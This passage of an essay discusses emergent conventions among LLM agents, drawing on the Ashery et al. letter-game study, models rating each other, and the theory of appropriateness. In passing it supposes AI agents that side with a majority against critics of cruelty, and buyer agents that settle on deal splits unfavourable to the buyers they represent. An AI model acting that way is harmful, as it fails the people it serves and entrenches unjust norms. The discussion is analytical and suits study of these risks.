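In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied conventions among 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's instructions include its last five interactions and the goal of maximising its own score, but not the fact that it belongs to a group.

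For all four models tested, groups agreed on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. So did groups of 200. Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups settled on some letters much more often than others.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they consistently settled on A because each agent already preferred it. More surprisingly, groups choosing between Q and M favoured M, even though an agent with no history chose each letter about half the time.

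The bias was in how agents responded to experience. If an agent running on Llama 3.1 played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, it plays M next 85% of the time. If it played Q and then M and failed both times, it plays Q next only 45% of the time. Without a bias, these figures would be the same. By their third interaction, agents choose M 56% of the time, and M's lead grows because an agent that succeeds nearly always repeats its choice. A developer who tested the model's first choices would have found no preference between the letters.

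Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a group in full agreement and added agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. With Llama 3, as few as 2% were enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could take 67%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M without any such agents. Ashery and colleagues compare these figures with a threshold of about 25% in an earlier experiment with people.

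A single Zaire wins over any number of Xannons, but in the letter game a committed minority changes everybody's choice only if it reaches a threshold size. A smaller minority leaves the group divided.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a letter of the alphabet is a very trivial convention. The only value involved in the experiment was a high score, and that came from the instructions. Ashery and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with norms about subjects like gender and race.

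### Models that judge models

In the letter game, only the record in each agent's instructions changed. Training a model on another model's judgments changes the model itself, including what it tends to favour. The experiments on flattery with simulated users trained models this way, but the researchers had decided what those users wanted, so the preferences came from people.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a similar role for a language model as judge. A person could write a norm in ordinary language, and the model could classify whether an agent's behaviour complies. The model might misinterpret the norm, but its classification would at least be based on a written statement.

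Now suppose there are no instructions. Two models rate each other's answers, and training moves each model towards answers the other rates highly. If both start out preferring short answers, they will keep preferring them, and the same is true of long answers. The models have some preferences from the start because they learned from human writing.

If the two models' ratings differ, how fast each model learns can determine the rating they settle on. For example, one model might rate short answers 6 out of 10 and the other might rate them 3. If the first model moves a tenth of the way towards the other's rating in each round of training, while the second moves three tenths of the way towards the first's, both end up at 5.25, much closer to the first model's original rating. If both moved at the same rate, they would end up at 4.5. The slower learner has more influence, although learning slowly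 is no sign of better judgment.

Human writing can also bias what machines learn. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses using children's stories to teach machines how people behave. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion, and robots trained on them may perpetuate those norms. A newcomer who inferred a community's rules from its members' behaviour, and counted the robots as members, would then have new evidence for a norm that people had abandoned.

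### When convention is a good enough answer

Joel Leibo, who also worked on the berry experiment, and other researchers proposed a "theory of appropriateness" in 2024. In this theory, appropriate behaviour depends on the situation and on a community's conventions, which its members maintain by encouraging some behaviours and discouraging others. A joke that suits a comedy club may be wrong at a funeral. The theory could be used to answer the circularity objection by arguing that social norms by nature depend on other people's reactions, so this dependence is not a flaw in how agents learn them.

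How far this reply works depends on the kind of norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms. Whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of, while people often consider moral norms unconditional.

One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether your reason for following a norm would still hold if everyone else stopped. If all the other drivers in a country switched to the left, you should switch too, but if all the other agents started eating the poisonous berry, you would still do better to avoid it.

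The reply is adequate for greetings, dress, names and which side of the road to drive on. An AI that bows in one country and shakes hands in another isn't missing a deeper fact about greetings. The reply is inadequate for poison, and it seems wrong for cruelty, since a long-nosed minority has the same reason to object to cruelty however many people join in. Many norms rest partly on custom and partly on reasons independent of it. For example, taking off your shoes at the door shows respect only where people understand it that way, but you have reason to respect your host whatever the custom.

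A defender of the theory could answer that moral norms are also conventions, which people merely treat as unconditional. That may describe well how people acquire moral norms. But an AI with this target would side with the majority against anyone who condemned the majority's treatment of the long-nosed, at least until the critics won most people over.

Even for ordinary conventions, the reply works best when an AI joins a practice that people already have. AI agents that deal mostly with one another may develop their own conventions, and which ones they adopt may matter to people. Suppose agents that buy and sell on people's behalf routinely give sellers 60% of the gains from each deal. Each agent has a reason to keep doing this, because a buyer's agent that insisted on half would lose deals, but that gives the buyers no reason to think the split is fair.
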